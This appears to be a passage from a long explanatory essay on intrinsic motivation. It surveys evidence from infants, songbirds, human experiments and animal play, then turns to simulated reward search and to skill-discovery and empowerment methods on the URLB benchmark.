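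Suppose a mobile moves whenever a baby kicks and never otherwise. A baby that only wanted movement would have no reason to lie still, except to rest. But if it kicked all the time, the mutual information between its actions and the mobile's movement would be 0 bits, because its actions would never vary. Kicking half the time would halve the movement but raise the mutual information to 1 bit, so a baby with a control reward should alternate between kicking and lying still. A baby trying to find out whether it is moving the mobile should also alternate, but it could stop alternating once it was sure.

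The smiling is the best evidence that control itself is pleasant, since the effects were the same and only their cause differed. But an effect is also easier to predict when it follows your own kick, so the babies may have been enjoying a correct prediction. Rovee-Collier thought that control seemed to have replaced the movement as the reward. If she was right, babies might start kicking because they like the movement and only later come to enjoy controlling it.

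### Dopamine in singing finches

Since the same behaviour can have several motives, some researchers have looked for the reward signal in the brain. Midbrain neurons that release dopamine respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. Barto and colleagues note that in monkeys, the activity of these neurons closely follows the error that a reinforcement learner uses to correct its estimates $V(s)$. The neurons also respond to new sights and sounds until these become familiar, so a burst of dopamine isn't by itself a sign of mastery.

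A young male zebra finch learns a song from an adult and practises it for weeks without being given food for getting it right. In *Dopamine Neurons Encode Performance Error in Singing Birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons while adult finches sang. About half the times a bird sang a particular syllable, a loudspeaker distorted what it heard. The neurons became less active than usual after a distorted syllable and more active than usual after an undistorted one.

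The bird had sung the undistorted syllable thousands of times before, so novelty can't explain the extra activity. The activity makes sense if the bird had learned that this syllable often went wrong, and this time it went better than expected.

However, those finches were adults that already knew their song, and the distortion was artificial. Two studies from 2025 measured dopamine in young finches that were still learning. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues, in *Natural Behaviour Is Learned Through Dopamine-Mediated Reinforcement*, found that dopamine rose when an attempt at a syllable was closer to the bird's eventual adult version than its recent attempts had been, and fell when the attempt was further away. These dopamine changes also predicted how the song would change. Qi, Schreiner and colleagues, in *Dual Neuromodulatory Dynamics Underlie Birdsong Learning*, found that dopamine tracked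 the quality of the song from one attempt to the next. Young finches also need dopamine signalling in this part of the brain to copy the song successfully.

A simple model shows how this relates to learning progress. Let $q$ be the quality of one attempt and $\bar q$ the quality that the bird expects, which it updates after each attempt:

$$\delta = q - \bar q, \qquad \bar q \leftarrow \bar q + \eta\,\delta$$

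Here $\delta$ stands for the dopamine signal and $\eta$ is a small step size. If we add up the signal over many attempts, we get

$$\sum \delta = \frac{\bar q_{\text{end}} - \bar q_{\text{start}}}{\eta}$$

The signal's total is positive only if the bird has improved, and its average is zero once the bird's song stops changing, so the signal is very like a measure of learning progress.

This doesn't mean that finches seek learning progress. In the model, the reward is $q$, the quality of the syllable, and $\delta$ is only the correction that the bird learns from. A bird that wanted as much $\delta$ as possible would get bored with its best song and start on another, but adult zebra finches keep singing the same song, as they would if they wanted as much $q$ as possible.

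The recordings are the most direct evidence that a brain can judge its own performance and learn from the result without food or praise. But they cover only singing, which evolution made important for courtship, and only one target, the song the bird heard from its tutor. They aren't evidence that a finch would get the same signal from learning to open a hasp.

### Do people choose what they are getting better at?

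Ten, Kaushik and colleagues tested this in *Humans Monitor Learning Progress in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2021). Several hundred adults could switch freely between four activities, each of which involved predicting which foods imaginary creatures liked. The activities ranged from very easy to impossible, because the answers in one were random. Some participants knew they would be tested afterwards, while others were free to do what they liked.

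The researchers then fitted models that predicted each choice from the person's success rate at each activity, their recent learning progress, or both. Success rates helped explain why people avoided easy activities, but the models that fitted best also included learning progress. People were therefore sensitive to something like the reward that Oudeyer, a co-author of the study, had built into robots.

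Expected gain is a weak explanation for the participants who weren't facing a test, since nothing depended on what they learned. It is harder to tell which quantity guided their choices. A person who goes from 50% to 70% success is making progress, but is also practising something neither too easy nor too hard, so a preference for moderate difficulty would predict many of the same choices. A good fit therefore shows that learning progress is a useful predictor of what people do, but not that they compare two success rates in their heads.

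### Alchemy, star machines and pilots

For control, the largest study is *Empowerment Contributes to Exploration Behaviour in a Creative Video Game* (2023), by Brändle, Stocks and colleagues. They analysed data from 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with four elements and combine them to make up to 720 objects. They preferred combinations that seemed likely to work, but they also favoured objects that would let them make many more objects. The second preference disappeared in a version of the game without recognisable names, where players couldn't use what they knew about the world to guess what an object might be useful for.

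The researchers call this a drive for empowerment, but in this game a preference for empowerment leads to much the same choices as a preference for later success. Anyone who wants to collect as many objects as possible should first make the ones that lead to the most new objects, just as a chess player develops pieces without valuing mobility in itself.

Dai and Gopnik, in *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, compared control with two other possible motives in a similar game. About 40 adults spent up to ten minutes combining coloured objects in a pot to find a hidden rule. When an action scored one standard deviation higher on empowerment, the odds that people chose it rose by 49%. The increase was 12% for a measure of novelty, which the researchers used as a stand-in for information gain, and 10% for entropy, a measure of how broadly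 people explored. A 49% increase in the odds would raise a 1% chance of choosing an action to only about 1.5%.

People whose exploration scored higher on empowerment also did better on 12 questions about new combinations. This result is shaky because the three measures together did not predict accuracy significantly better than using none of them ($p = 0.084$). In a second experiment, another 40 adults had to work out which features of an object set off a detector. Empowerment again had the strongest effect on what people chose to test, and both empowerment and information gain clearly predicted whether they found the right features.

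In both experiments, the researchers told people to find a rule and paid a bonus for performance. Actions with reliable and distinct results are good tests of a rule, so people could have chosen them to earn the bonus. The link with accuracy may also arise because someone who has worked out the rule can more easily produce the results they want.

Yiu and colleagues tried to separate control from variety. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines, each of which took in a star through one of three slots and produced another star. The first always made a star of the same size. The second made a small, medium or large star depending on the slot. The third made one of those sizes at random. A person who chooses the slot has $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits of control over the second machine and none over the other two.

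The researchers then asked people which machine they would keep for work, to make new things, and which they would keep for play. For work, 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the controllable machine with three sizes, where random choice would give 33%. For play, 31% of children and 59% of adults chose it, and the children's choices were spread evenly over the three machines.

The question about play comes closer to testing what people find rewarding in itself, and the children showed no preference for control when answering it. They may still enjoy control, because a machine that produces surprises is also fun and the two attractions may have cancelled out. But the preference for control was strongest where control was most obviously useful for making something. Free play in an open world such as Crafter, where researchers have compared children, adults and artificial agents, gives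 people more freedom to show what they enjoy.

A second study gave 66 children and 60 adults a choice between two machines. One let people control the size of a star while its brightness varied at random, and the other did the reverse. When asked to make things bigger, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the machine that controlled size, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that children can tell which kind of variation they control. But because the researchers told them what to make, it is little evidence of whether they would want that control for its own sake.

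As with the babies, the star machines also don't separate control from predictability, because the random machine is both uncontrollable and unpredictable. Raab, Foord and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability*. Their 90 participants, aged 8 to 25, chose between coloured planes that flew around three islands. One pilot's destination depended on the plane's colour, so the participant's choice affected where the plane went. The other pilot followed a fixed route whatever the colour. Both pilots kept to their rule equally often, 80% or 90% of the time depending on the round, so someone who knew the rules could predict both equally well but control only one.

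The pilots changed without warning, and participants had to work out who was flying. Children could do this, and accuracy improved with age. Younger participants relied more on evidence from trying planes at random. Older ones more often picked a plane that would reveal the pilot because it would go to a different island under each. Raab and colleagues were studying how people detect control, and participants expected to earn more for getting it right, so we can't conclude that anyone enjoyed having control. The design could test this by letting people choose a pilot when nothing depended on the choice. If they preferred the one they could steer, predictability would not explain the preference.

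### Flow

*Flow* is the experience of being completely absorbed in an activity and enjoying it for its own sake, usually when it is challenging but manageable. In *A Computational Theory of the Subjective Experience of Flow* (2022), Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman propose that flow increases with the mutual information between the means a person uses and the end they want to achieve. They ran five experiments with several activities and measured flow directly instead of inferring it from choices. Raising the mutual information increased both flow and enjoyment of the activity.

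Suppose a player wins a point exactly when she hits a target. If she hits it half the time, knowing whether she hit it provides 1 bit of information about whether she won the point. If she hits it 90% of the time, it provides 0.47 bits, and if she never misses, it provides none. If the game awards points at random, knowing whether she hit the target provides no information about whether she won the point, however often she hits it. The theory therefore fits the common observation that people get bored when a game is too easy and when their actions don't matter.

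Yiu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that empowerment is related to flow. The two are related, but empowerment depends on what a player's choices could bring about, whereas the mutual information in the theory of flow depends on what actually happens. A player who can hit or miss the target at will has 1 bit of empowerment even if she always chooses to hit it. That mutual information is zero in her case, so the theory predicts that she will be bored. In this example, flow behaves more like learnability, $p(1-p)$, which is also highest when the agent succeeds half the time.

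The theory also assumes that the person already wants something, such as winning the point. It can help explain why some ways of pursuing a goal are more absorbing than others, but it doesn't predict which goals people would set themselves if left alone with a puzzle and nothing to win.

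## Whether such drives evolved because they build useful skills

If young animals enjoy mastery and control for their own sake, this enjoyment may have evolved because animals that practised early were better at things they later needed. If so, such rewards have survived millions of years of natural selection, which gives a designer some reason to copy them.

The argument starts from the delay between practice and benefit. A cub that wrestles with its sibling may fight better as an adult, but its first serious fight could be a year or more away. An agent that learns by trial and error strengthens whatever recently led to reward, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 0.00004 of its full value. The cub also can't find out whether wrestling helped until its childhood is over, when it is too late to wrestle more as a cub.

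Natural selection can favor a behavior even if no individual could learn that it helps. Suppose play raises an animal's chance of winning the one fight that decides its rank from 50% to 70%. The animal can't tell from a single fight whether play helped, but across a large population, players win more fights and leave more offspring. Even if they left only 1% more in each generation, the ratio of players to non-players would grow about 145-fold over 500 generations. If play's harms outweighed its benefits, selection would remove it. Animals could therefore inherit a liking for practice without knowing what it is for.

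This account fits White's evidence that exploration can be rewarding without ever having led to food. Singh and colleagues add that the chance to explore stays rewarding even if food never follows it, and that children start exploring very soon after birth.

But an inherited liking for practice could have evolved for some reason other than skill. If it evolved because it builds skills, we should expect three things:

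1. Animals that practise more become better at the adult skill.
2. Animals that practise more survive or breed better.
3. Young animals mostly practise what their species needs.

### Playful bears and fighting meerkats

The third prediction fits what biologists see. Lynda Sharpe, who studied meerkats in the Kalahari for eight years, notes in *Meerkats At Play* (Natural History, 2007) that lion cubs stalk and pounce while antelope fawns gallop and leap. Mammals also play mostly when they are young, when practice has the most time to benefit them.

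But other explanations predict the same things. A lion cub may pounce because a lion's body makes pouncing easy. *The practicality of practice*, which models play as preparation for adult life, cites the biologist Burghardt's suggestion that young mammals play so much because their mothers' milk gives them a reliable supply of energy.

The best support for the second prediction comes from brown bears observed at Pack Creek in Alaska between 1985 and 1994. In *Play behaviour and multi-year juvenile survival in free-ranging brown bears, Ursus arctos*, Fagen and Fagen (2009) found that young bears that played more were more likely to survive until they left their mothers.

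Playful cubs may survive more often only because they are healthier. Suppose 50 cubs are well fed and 50 are not, and that 80% of the first group and 40% of the second survive, whether or not they play. If 40 of the well-fed cubs and 10 of the others play a lot, 72% of the playful cubs will survive, compared with 48% of the rest, even though play has no effect on survival.

In *Experimental provisioning increases play in free-ranging meerkats* (2002), Sharpe, Clutton-Brock and colleagues gave wild meerkats extra food, and the animals played more. Fagen and Fagen therefore checked whether the link between play and survival in bear cubs could be explained by the cubs' condition, litter size, the supply of salmon and differences between mothers. They concluded that these factors alone could not explain it. This makes the bear study decent evidence that play helps survival, but if condition was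 measured only roughly, better-fed cubs might still have both played more and survived more. The result also doesn't show that the cubs survived because of a skill they had practised.

Sharpe tested the first prediction more directly in *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)* (2005). Meerkats play for about 3% of the day, mostly by wrestling, which uses energy they could have put into growth. Serious fighting later decides which of them breed. Sharpe followed 45 pups from eight litters, and some played much more than others. In one litter of nine, one pup played twice as often as two of its littermates.

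Play-fighting didn't make the meerkats better fighters. Those that won the dominant breeding position had not played more often as pups, or won more play-fights, than the littermates they defeated. Sharpe also found no sign that play made meerkats less aggressive towards their playmates or more committed to their group.

Sharpe argues that fighting matters so much to meerkats that if play doesn't improve it in them, it is unlikely to do so in any mammal. That seems too strong. If 20 hours of wrestling teach a pup all it can learn from wrestling, and even the least playful pup gets 30, then further hours make no difference, although every pup needed the first 20. Comparing pups that all play would not reveal this. An experimenter would have to stop some pups from playing, and as Sharpe explains in Natural History, nobody has managed this, even in captivity, without disrupting the animals'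 lives so much that the results mean little.

### What else play might be for

Researchers have proposed more than 30 benefits of play, including fitness, stress management and learning to recognise relatives. Sharpe thinks the most likely one is that play promotes the growth of the cerebral cortex, partly because of research on rats. *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests* describes two other hypotheses. The *motor training* hypothesis is that play improves movement by developing the muscles, bones, heart and nervous system. The *training for the unexpected* hypothesis is that animals seek out unexpected situations and so learn to cope with them.

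These alternatives would give a designer different reasons to copy the drive, or none. A robot's motors don't get stronger when it wrestles, so a drive that evolved to build muscle would wear them out with no benefit. An animal training for the unexpected probably has to give up some control for a while, and a reward for control would discourage that. A reward for surprise would be closer to what such an animal needs.

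Play may also be several different behaviours with separate evolutionary histories. *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context*, a study of wild orangutans, notes that biologists still debate whether playing with others, playing with objects and running about evolved independently and serve different functions, and that few field studies support any of the many theories about why play evolved. The findings on bears and meerkats may therefore each apply to some kinds of play but not to play in general.

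### Breeding a reward in simulation

Singh and colleagues simulated the same animal with thousands of different rewards in two small worlds to see which reward left it fittest. In their framework, the animal learns from its reward, and the researchers score its life using a separate measure of fitness.

The first world is a 6 × 6 grid of four connected rooms, with boxes in two of the corners. The agent can walk, open a box or eat. A closed box contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it in the step after opening the box. An open box closes again after ten steps on average. The agent's fitness is the number of meals it eats. In the harsher of two versions, it lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes contain no food for the first 10,000, so nothing it does in the first half of its life can raise its fitness directly.

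Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards, which could depend on the agent's hunger and whether the boxes were open, but not on its location. The table compares the best of these in the harsher version with the best reward that depended only on eating.

| Situation | Best reward | Best reward for eating only |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
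| Hungry, has just opened a box | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, anything else | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Under the best reward, a hungry agent gets 0.04 more for opening a box than for anything else it can do, whether or not there is food inside. It therefore spends the first half of its life running between the boxes and opening them. This teaches it the route, so it can start eating as soon as food appears. It also takes food from both boxes in turn, because walking from one to the other usually takes fewer than the ten steps it would have to wait for a box to close. The agent rewarded only for eating mostly waits beside one box and eats less over its life.

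The search found this reward because every world required the agent to open boxes, and a fixed reward could encourage that. The positions of the boxes varied, so each agent had to learn where its own were. The researchers had made this possible by allowing rewards to depend on the boxes.

The second world again has the bird, the worm and three corridors, but this time the bird can't see a worm until it is on the same square. The bird plans with a model that it learns from experience. The model doesn't include where the bird has recently looked, so after finding a worm, the bird keeps expecting another in the same place, although the next one always appears in a different corridor. The search could combine a reward for eating with the bonus for actions the bird hadn't taken recently.

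Over 10,000 steps, birds rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate 1.1 worms on average. Birds that moved at random ate 61, and birds with the best reward ate 409. The best reward gave nearly seven times as much weight to the bonus for repeating an action after a long gap as to eating. Such repetition does nothing for fitness by itself, but it kept the bird moving through all the corridors when its own plans would have kept it in one.

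These results are good evidence that selection can favour rewards for things with no direct fitness value. Singh and colleagues see directness as a matter of degree, since even sex only predicts reproductive success, though more closely than childhood play does. But neither winning reward is for mastery or control. The candidates didn't include learning progress or empowerment, so the search couldn't have picked them.

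### Which general drive does best?

In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) compared six intrinsic rewards in simulated worlds, including novelty, surprise, empowerment and information gain. Information gain rewards an agent for how much each step changes its model of the world, so it is the closest of the six to a mastery reward. Most of the worlds had about 100 states, arranged in rooms and corridors. Some contained a room that was easy to enter and hard to leave, a room with exits to many distant places, or a room where actions had partly random results.

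No reward was best in every environment. The novelty reward was among the best at getting the agent to visit every state when the states formed a straight line, but among the worst when the path kept branching. There, the agent sometimes headed for a state it already knew to be rare instead of trying an untested action, so it missed whole branches. Surprise-seeking agents ended up spending much of their time in the random room. If selection favored some of these drives over others, which ones it favored would depend on the sort of world an animal's ancestors lived in.

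The researchers also tested how quickly the agents could reach a task reward in 135 kinds of world. In one test, a simple version of a later task, the agent explored freely for 2,000 steps before the researchers placed the reward and told it the location. Agents driven by information gain did best in this test, and also when the reward was there from the start but unannounced. Agents driven by novelty did best when the reward appeared late and they had to find it without help. An agent that combined the two drives, with three-quarters of the weight on information gain, was close to the best in all three tests.

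Agents rewarded for empowerment did badly throughout. These agents started with no knowledge of the world, so they expected an untried action to lead to each of 100 states with a probability of 1%. All untried actions therefore looked the same, and a choice between them appeared to give 0 bits of control. A familiar junction with four reliable exits gives $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. So the agents stayed in places they knew and never found out that other places offered more control. When given a correct model of the whole world, the agents spent most of their time in the room with the most exits.

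Gruaz and colleagues point out that this is a slightly unfair test, because researchers designed empowerment for agents that already know how their world works. But a newborn animal doesn't know how its world works, so a drive for control could guide it only if it also had some curiosity or inherited some knowledge.

Animals can also die while they explore. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, put agents in a grid with walls, slippery ice and lava. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that sought information gain discovered the most, but it often slid into the lava and died because it kept going back to the ice, whose effects it could never fully predict. An agent that sought empowerment never died, because it never left the square where it started. An agent rewarded with the sum of the two explored most of the grid and avoided dangerous places once it had recognised them.

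Mantiuk and colleagues then let a more sophisticated agent, which learned from images, practise with intrinsic rewards alone before testing it on new layouts with a task reward. Novelty and information gain prepared it best for predictable worlds, while empowerment prepared it better for worlds where walls or balls moved at random. There, the agent seeking information gain wasted time watching the moving walls, but the one seeking empowerment kept moving because standing still no longer preserved its options. Adding or multiplying information gain and empowerment generally worked at least as well as either alone.

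These worlds are all small, and the main skill they require is getting around. The researchers also chose which rewards to combine, so no combination had to outcompete others over generations. Still, the results suggest that an animal with much to discover and many ways to die would do better with a mixture of drives than with a drive for control alone.

### One drive or many?

Jacob Cannell and Steven Byrnes, who both write about neuroscience and artificial intelligence, disagree about how much a single general drive can explain. Cannell thinks most of what animals and people want comes from a drive for empowerment, together with curiosity, which serves it. His main exceptions are sex and the bonds that make us care about family and allies. Byrnes thinks we have many specific innate drives, which together tend to give us more options. For example, fear of heights prevents falls without our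 having to calculate how many options a fall would remove.

Play-fighting became one of their test cases. They disagree about why a kitten wrestles with its sibling instead of lying down. Byrnes says the kitten has an innate desire to play-fight. It can't have learned that wrestling would make it a better fighter as an adult, and it may never have seen a real fight.

Cannell replies that a drive for empowerment serves to secure distant benefits, because an animal that seeks more options now will tend to do well later without having to foresee how. He describes a young dog and cat that developed a chasing game. The cat can do very little when the dog pins it down, so it learned to stay within reach of an escape route. The dog gains control by catching the cat. One drive explains both animals' behavior, which Cannell finds much simpler than a separate drive for every situation.

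This explains how the animals play once they have started, but as Byrnes objects, it doesn't explain why they start. The cat had learned that it almost always loses at wrestling, so if it wanted to keep its options open, it could have stayed on a high shelf. A mastery reward would explain its choice better than empowerment, because the cat could enjoy getting better at escaping without looking ahead to adulthood. But it could also enjoy getting better at many other things, so a mastery reward alone doesn't explain why so many young mammals choose wrestling.

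Byrnes makes a similar argument about newborn bats, which he says flap their wings constantly while human babies don't flap their arms. Flapping achieves nothing for either at that age. It is worth practising only if the animal will one day fly, and a newborn bat has no way to know that. Cannell thinks their different bodies explain most of this, because a bat's long arms are built for flapping and a general drive would lead it to flap them. He also accepts that bats may inherit a tendency to try flapping, which the general drive then improves.

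Byrnes also points out that rats still play after surgeons remove their cortex, which suggests that the desire to play comes from older parts of the brain. Cannell answers that rats rely on their cortex much less than people do, and that the brainstem is far too small to hold a separate reward for everything a person can learn. Byrnes agrees that nobody has an innate drive for ballet or touch-typing. Both therefore accept a mixture but disagree about the proportions.

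### Telling the two views apart

Both views predict that kittens pounce and fawns leap, so observing these behaviors does little to decide between them. A useful test needs an activity that gives the animal control but had no equivalent in its ancestors' lives, or one that mattered to its ancestors but gives it no control now.

Babies who kick to move a mobile tied to their foot are an example of the first kind, since their ancestors had no such mobiles. This is evidence for some general drive, unless the babies just like the movement.

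For the second kind, an experimenter could raise bats away from other bats and fit them with a device that gave flapping no more effect than other arm movements. If the bats still flapped much more than they made those other movements from the start, a general drive for control would be a poor explanation. Researchers could test Cannell's argument about bodies in a simulation by putting an agent rewarded only for empowerment in an accurate model of a newborn bat's body, giving it no knowledge of flight, and seeing whether it chose to flap.

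Without such tests, Byrnes seems to have the better explanation of why animals start to play-fight, and Cannell has a good explanation of how people learn so many things for which evolution could not have built specific drives. The simulations of Singh and colleagues suggest how both explanations could be true. The search produced a specific liking for boxes in a world where boxes always mattered, and a much more general liking for neglected actions in a world where the worm kept moving.

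### Copying only the general drive

If animals have both a general drive and rewards for specific movements, a robot with only the general drive lacks something that animals have. Byrnes imagines two learners in identical bodies, one with only a general reward for empowerment and the other also rewarded for a few movements known to suit that body. He expects the second to learn faster and more reliably, especially at the beginning.

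The earlier kitchen example shows how much this could matter. A reward that found 30 of 50 useful activities left the robot with a 22% chance of having all three skills that a task needs. Suppose 25 of the 50, such as gripping, pouring and opening doors, are useful in almost every home, and the designer adds a specific reward for each. The general reward would have found about 15 of these anyway, so the robot gains about 10 more, for a total of about 40. If misses are still independent, its chance of having all three skills rises to about 51%. The robot still depends on the general reward for the other 25 activities, which the designer couldn't list.

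Specific rewards have their own risk, since a robot rewarded for opening doors will keep opening them in a home where they should stay shut. But restraint is among the things evolution added to the general drive. Cannell himself says empowerment doesn't explain why his cat keeps its claws partly in and his dog doesn't bite hard, and he suggests this comes from something like empathy. A household robot with only the general drive would have a reason to practise catching the family cat, but not to be gentle with it.

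## Transfer tests with simulated bodies

A robot with only a general drive may still be worth building if practice under that drive helps it learn later tasks. Researchers usually test this on simulated bodies, in two stages. First, the agent controls a body with only an intrinsic reward, typically for 2 million steps. Then it trains on a task, such as running, with the task reward, typically for 100,000 steps. Transfer is the difference between its score and that of a second agent that starts untrained and gets the same 100,000 steps on the task.

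*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) turned this procedure into a standard test, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. It has three bodies with four tasks each. A two-legged walker, which can move only within a vertical plane, has to stand, walk, run and flip. A four-legged body has to stand, walk, run and jump. A robot arm has to reach for four different places. Every agent uses the same learning algorithm, so differences between them should come from the intrinsic reward. The *expert score* on a task is the score that algorithm reaches after 2 million steps with the task reward, and an agent solves the benchmark if it reaches the expert score in 100,000 steps.

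### What the score leaves out

The score does not count practice steps. The agent practices with one body for 2 million steps, then trains for 100,000 steps on each of four tasks, for a total of 2.4 million. Training a separate expert for each task takes 8 million steps in total, so practice reduces the training needed if the agent gets close to the expert scores. But an agent without practice could also train for 2.4 million steps, or 600,000 per task, and the standard comparison gives it only 100,000 per task.

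The agent also practises in almost the same environment where researchers later test it. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports near-optimal scores for a method that learns a model of the world during practice. The paper names the similarity between practice and test environments as the benchmark's main limitation, because it makes the model easier to learn. Practice still helped in a second benchmark that disturbed the environment. A household robot would face a bigger change, such as a different kitchen.

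All twelve tasks involve standing, moving from place to place or reaching, and an agent that has moved its body around for 2 million steps will have done parts of most of them by accident. No task needs several skills in a particular order, as making tea does. The test also makes little use of a repertoire of skills. An agent that has discovered skills tries some of them for the first 4,000 steps, keeps the one that scores best, and spends the other 96,000 steps changing it. The score therefore mostly measures how good a starting point the agent found for each individual task.

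### Eight rewards on three bodies

The benchmark compares eight methods, three of which reward some kind of surprise. ICM rewards prediction errors. RND rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed, randomly chosen neural network, which tend to be large for unfamiliar observations. Disagreement trains five predictors and rewards the agent for going where their predictions differ. With enough experience, the predictions converge even for a noisy television, so this is the closest of the eight to a mastery reward, though none of them rewards learning progress itself.

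APT and ProtoRL reward the agent for *coverage*, which means reaching states unlike those it has already visited. The other three methods discover skills. DIAYN, from *Diversity is All You Need*, rewards skills that a classifier can tell apart. SMM and APS combine this kind of reward with one for coverage.

In *CIC*, Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022) reran all eight with the benchmark's code. The table gives average scores after 2 million steps of practice, as percentages of the expert score. These agents received exact measurements of the body's state instead of camera images. The averages are calculated from the published scores for each task and can differ by a point from those the paper reports.

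| Reward during practice | Walker | Four-legged body | Arm | All 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 69 | 28 | 49 | 49 |
| Surprise: ICM | 59 | 20 | 49 | 43 |
| Surprise: Disagreement | 50 | 43 | 60 | 51 |
| Surprise: RND | 69 | 67 | 53 | 63 |
| Coverage: APT | 73 | 78 | 45 | 65 |
| Coverage: ProtoRL | 68 | 59 | 67 | 65 |
| Skills: DIAYN | 45 | 71 | 15 | 44 |
| Skills and coverage: SMM | 71 | 11 | 21 | 34 |
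| Skills and coverage: APS | 51 | 48 | 38 | 46 |

On average, the agent did worse after practising with any of the three skill-discovery methods than it did without practice. The two coverage methods gained about 16 points. Disagreement, the method closest to a reward for mastery, gained only 2.

The results behind these averages differ greatly between bodies. DIAYN raised the four-legged body's score from 28% to 71% but cut the arm's from 49% to 15%. As an earlier section described, DIAYN tends to learn static poses. Some of these may keep a four-legged body on its feet, which is most of what standing requires and a good start for walking. An arm that has learned to hold still has to unlearn this before it can reach for anything.

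Practice helped more when the agents saw only camera images. On the walker's flip, an agent that had not practised scored 81 points and one that had practised with Disagreement scored 339. The skill discovery methods again scored lower, with 114 points for DIAYN and 38 for APS. Practice probably helps partly by teaching the agent to interpret the images, which an agent without practice has to learn along with the flip in the same 100,000 steps.

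### When more practice hurts

Laskin and colleagues measured how agents' scores changed with longer practice, for 18 combinations of body, type of method and type of observation. In nine of them the score stayed flat or fell, although one would expect an agent to adapt faster the longer it has practised. The researchers regard this as potentially the biggest drawback of the methods they tested.

APT and APS show the problem well because APS adds a skill reward to APT's coverage reward. The table compares scores after short and long periods of practice.

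| | APT, 100,000 steps | APT, 2 million steps | APS, 100,000 steps | APS, 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 78 | 73 | 74 | 51 |
| Four-legged body | 34 | 78 | 66 | 48 |
| Arm | 71 | 45 | 81 | 38 |
| All 12 tasks | 61 | 65 | 74 | 46 |

After 100,000 steps, APS, a skill-discovery method, had the best average of all eight methods, well ahead of RND, which came second with 62%. After 2 million steps, APS's score had fallen by more than a third. Skill discovery therefore ranks low in the benchmark partly because of when the researchers measured performance.

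It isn't clear why APS declined. The agent may have kept refining behaviour that suited the intrinsic reward and become harder to retrain. The adaptation method may also be at fault, since each agent just keeps training the networks it developed during practice, now with a new reward. Laskin and colleagues suggest that better adaptation methods might help.

### The 79% gain

In an appendix to the benchmark, Laskin and colleagues suggested why skill discovery did badly. Earlier tests had ended an episode when the body fell over, which probably explains the good results with the one-legged Hopper. The benchmark's episodes have a fixed length and continue after a fall, so a body can do far more things, most of which involve lying on the floor. DIAYN had only 16 skill labels in the benchmark, and the 16 behaviours that a classifier can most easily tell apart may all involve lying down.

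Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC) therefore allows many more skills. It describes each skill with 64 numbers between 0 and 1, while APS uses 10. The classifier gets a batch of movements and the skills that produced them, and learns to match them up. One neural network turns each movement into a point in an abstract space, and another does the same for each skill. Training brings matching points together and pushes the others apart. When Laskin and colleagues used fewer than 10 numbers per skill, the skills did poorly before any training on a task.

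After 2 million steps of practice, CIC scored 77% of the expert level, and APS, the next best skill-discovery method, scored 43%. This is the 79% gain Laskin and colleagues claim. The scores are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of runs so that a few lucky runs don't skew the result. CIC also beat ProtoRL, the best of the other methods by this measure, by 18%.

Neither figure measures transfer, because neither compares CIC with an agent that hadn't practised. That agent's ordinary average over the twelve tasks was 49% and CIC's was 76%, so practice raised the score by 27 points, or 56%. That is still a large effect, and CIC was the first skill-discovery method to lead the benchmark. But the 79% figure is CIC's margin over a rival that had scored 74% earlier, after a twentieth of the practice.

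### How much of the gain was coverage?

CIC starts from the mutual information between a movement $\tau$ (a state and the one after it) and the skill $z$:

$$I(\tau;z) = H(\tau) - H(\tau \mid z)$$

The first term is large when the agent moves in many different ways, so it measures coverage. The second is small when each skill reliably produces its own kind of movement, so subtracting it rewards control.

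The version that Laskin and colleagues tested on the benchmark rewards only the first term. For each movement, the program finds the point $h$ that the classifier's network assigns to it and compares it with the $k$ most similar movements in a sample of past experience, $h_1,\dots,h_k$. The reward is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\|h-h_i\|$$

The reward is 0 if the nearest past movements are all at a distance of 1, and 1.39 if they are all at a distance of 4. The agent therefore gets a larger reward for movements it has seldom made. It gets no reward for making its skills easy to tell apart.

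Laskin and colleagues chose to reward coverage alone because it worked best. On later tasks with the walker and the four-legged body, the agent's average score was 0.78 with this reward and 0.62 when the reward also included the classifier's score, which rewards control directly. Almost all of the loss was on the four-legged body, where the score fell from 0.74 to 0.44. With only three runs per task, a small difference would mean little, but this one is large.

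When the researchers removed the classifier's training but kept the coverage reward, the four-legged body stopped earning any reward for standing during practice. The classifier seems to be needed for the distances between movements. It places similar movements close together, so an agent can't collect reward for endless small variations on one movement. Replacing the coverage reward with the classifier's score led to the same loss of reward for standing.

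APT gives a rough idea of how much coverage can do without skills. Its coverage reward is very similar to CIC's, but it measures distance in a space that it learns by predicting movements and the actions that caused them. By interquartile mean, APS scored 0.43, APT 0.65 and CIC 0.77. So an agent without skills achieved about two-thirds of CIC's lead over APS. The remaining third could come from CIC's better distance measure, from the chance to try several skills at the start of a task, or from both.

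Even that third depends on which body is used. CIC led by 9 points on the walker and 29 on the arm, but on the four-legged body APT beat CIC on three of the four tasks and averaged 78% to CIC's 73%.

### Practising control in a maze

A more direct test of control is to reward an agent for empowerment alone and then give it a task. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test in a grid world with walls, where the task was to reach a particular cell.

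With a horizon of 32 steps, they met the usual problem that nearly every cell has the same empowerment. They therefore added up empowerment over all horizons and gave the longer ones less weight:

$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{H}\lambda^k\,\mathcal{E}_{k+1}(s)$$

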